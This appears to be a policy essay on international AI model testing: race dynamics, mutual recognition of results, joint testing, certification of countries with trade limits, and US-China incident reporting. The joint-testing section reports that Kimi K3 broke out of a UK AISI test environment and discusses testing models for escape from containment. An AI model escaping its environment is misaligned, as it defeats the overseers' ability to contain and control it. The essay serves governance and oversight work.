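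Knowing more about a rival can also make the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and complete enmity, the average lead is one-third, so average safety falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 once both sides know their relative positions. This matters for any agreement between governments, because evidence that a rival tests its models is reassuring in the simpler game, but evidence of how close the rival is may encourage both sides to hurry.

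The paper's model fits a slowdown in development better than a test before release. In the model, every increase in safety slows a team down, but a developer can often keep working during a government test. The model also assumes that one team wins everything, whereas countries that sell competing AI products year after year have more opportunities to respond if a rival stops testing.

### Recognising each other's tests

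Two governments that trust each other could accept each other's results. If the United States and Britain each took 30 days to test a model, and Britain had to wait for the Americans to finish, the developer would spend 60 days in testing. Accepting each other's results would cut that to 30. Testing simultaneously would save just as much time and would also let each government check the other's work.

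The country that accepts a result has to know that the tests were hard enough, that the testers had a version without safeguards, and that the developer released the same model they examined. The developer could prove the last point with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights.

The difficulty of the tests is harder to check without seeing the questions, some of which are classified. American and British intelligence agencies already share secrets, so they could probably check each other's tests. China and the United States could not, so each would have to take its rival's word that a dangerous model was safe. A certificate from the CAC would also currently provide little information about a model's hacking ability.

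### Joint testing by national institutes

National testers already work together. They formed an international network in 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, false statements and performance in several languages. These subjects are fairly harmless, which made the exercise easier to share. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods, according to AISI.

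The joint test of Kimi K3 covered a more sensitive subject, but Moonshot's model was publicly available and the testers didn't need a Chinese agency's help. One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public set of hacking tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (UK AISI / CAISI). Chinese officials could run the same tasks on the same model and compare results without either side revealing a secret, although developers can train their models on public tasks.

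A joint test of an unreleased closed model would need more trust. The developer could keep the weights on its own computers and let the testers send in tasks, but the testers would have to verify that they were using the real model at full strength. The developer, and perhaps its government, would also learn from the tasks which attacks the testers considered important. American officials are unlikely to show Chinese testers a new way into a power grid, or to let them use an unreleased model that might find one.

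It would be safer for the two countries to begin with tests of whether a model escapes its environment. Officials in both have said they worry about this, and the tests can use made-up targets. They already have a Chinese model to study. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI test environment in August, though it didn't try to break into other organisations' websites. Any joint laboratory would need stronger containment than that environment had.

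### Certifying countries and limiting trade

In "International Governance of Civilian AI" (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors proposed that an international organisation certify countries rather than individual models or companies. It would check whether a country had adequate rules for AI and enforced them. Certified countries would then refuse imports containing AI from countries that failed, and might also stop selling those countries AI chips.

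The proposal draws on aviation, where an international body audits each country's safety oversight. The United States can stop a country's airlines from adding American routes if that country's oversight falls below the international standard. This gives airlines a reason to want their own governments to regulate well.

In the two-country game, trade limits could solve the prisoner's dilemma if they caused large enough losses. Suppose a country that skips testing while its rival tests loses 5 points in trade. Its total falls from 8 to 3, less than the 4 it would get by testing. But a country that tests while its rival skips still gets −6, so neither wants to start alone. Either the trade limits would have to begin at the same time as the tests, or a large enough group of countries would have to start together.

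The inspectors would mostly check laws, staffing and enforcement records. They could do much of this without seeing a model's weights, which makes the plan less threatening to developers than a foreign test. But a government could keep good public records while exempting a secret military project. To detect such a project, inspectors would need information about large data centres and the chips in them, which could reveal a country's military plans and its companies' costs.

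Enforcing the trade limits would be difficult too. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed an imported pump with help from an uncertified model. Open-weight models are even harder to control. MacCarthy suggests a narrower rule, under which cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face could host a foreign open model only after it passed American safety tests. That would keep many businesses from using an uncertified model, but it wouldn't stop a determined hacker who had a copy.

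The United States might not qualify for a certificate itself, because its scheme is voluntary and secret and excludes open-weight models. To use certification against China, the US government would first have to accept compulsory rules at home and probably foreign inspectors.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi's governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. The status of both is unclear, according to The Free Press Journal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who might have continued the work, don't appear to have met to discuss it at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

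A system for reporting AI incidents requires less trust than joint testing. If an American model accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick message could keep Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. Gong Ke wants the two governments to agree first on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

The receiving government would need technical evidence that the event was an accident, such as records of what the model did. Those records could reveal an unrepaired flaw or the model's best methods of attack. A report could leave out those methods and still identify the affected systems and the time of the attack. Each side would also have a reason to hide embarrassing incidents, although victims and security companies would discover some of them.

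The American and Chinese governments don't trust each other much. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying from American models on an industrial scale, and China's state security minister wrote in September that models such as Mythos could seriously endanger Chinese infrastructure. China Daily, a state newspaper, described the American executives' calls for a slowdown as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. These suspicions make joint testing of unreleased models unlikely soon, but they also give both governments a reason to want warning when a model gets loose.
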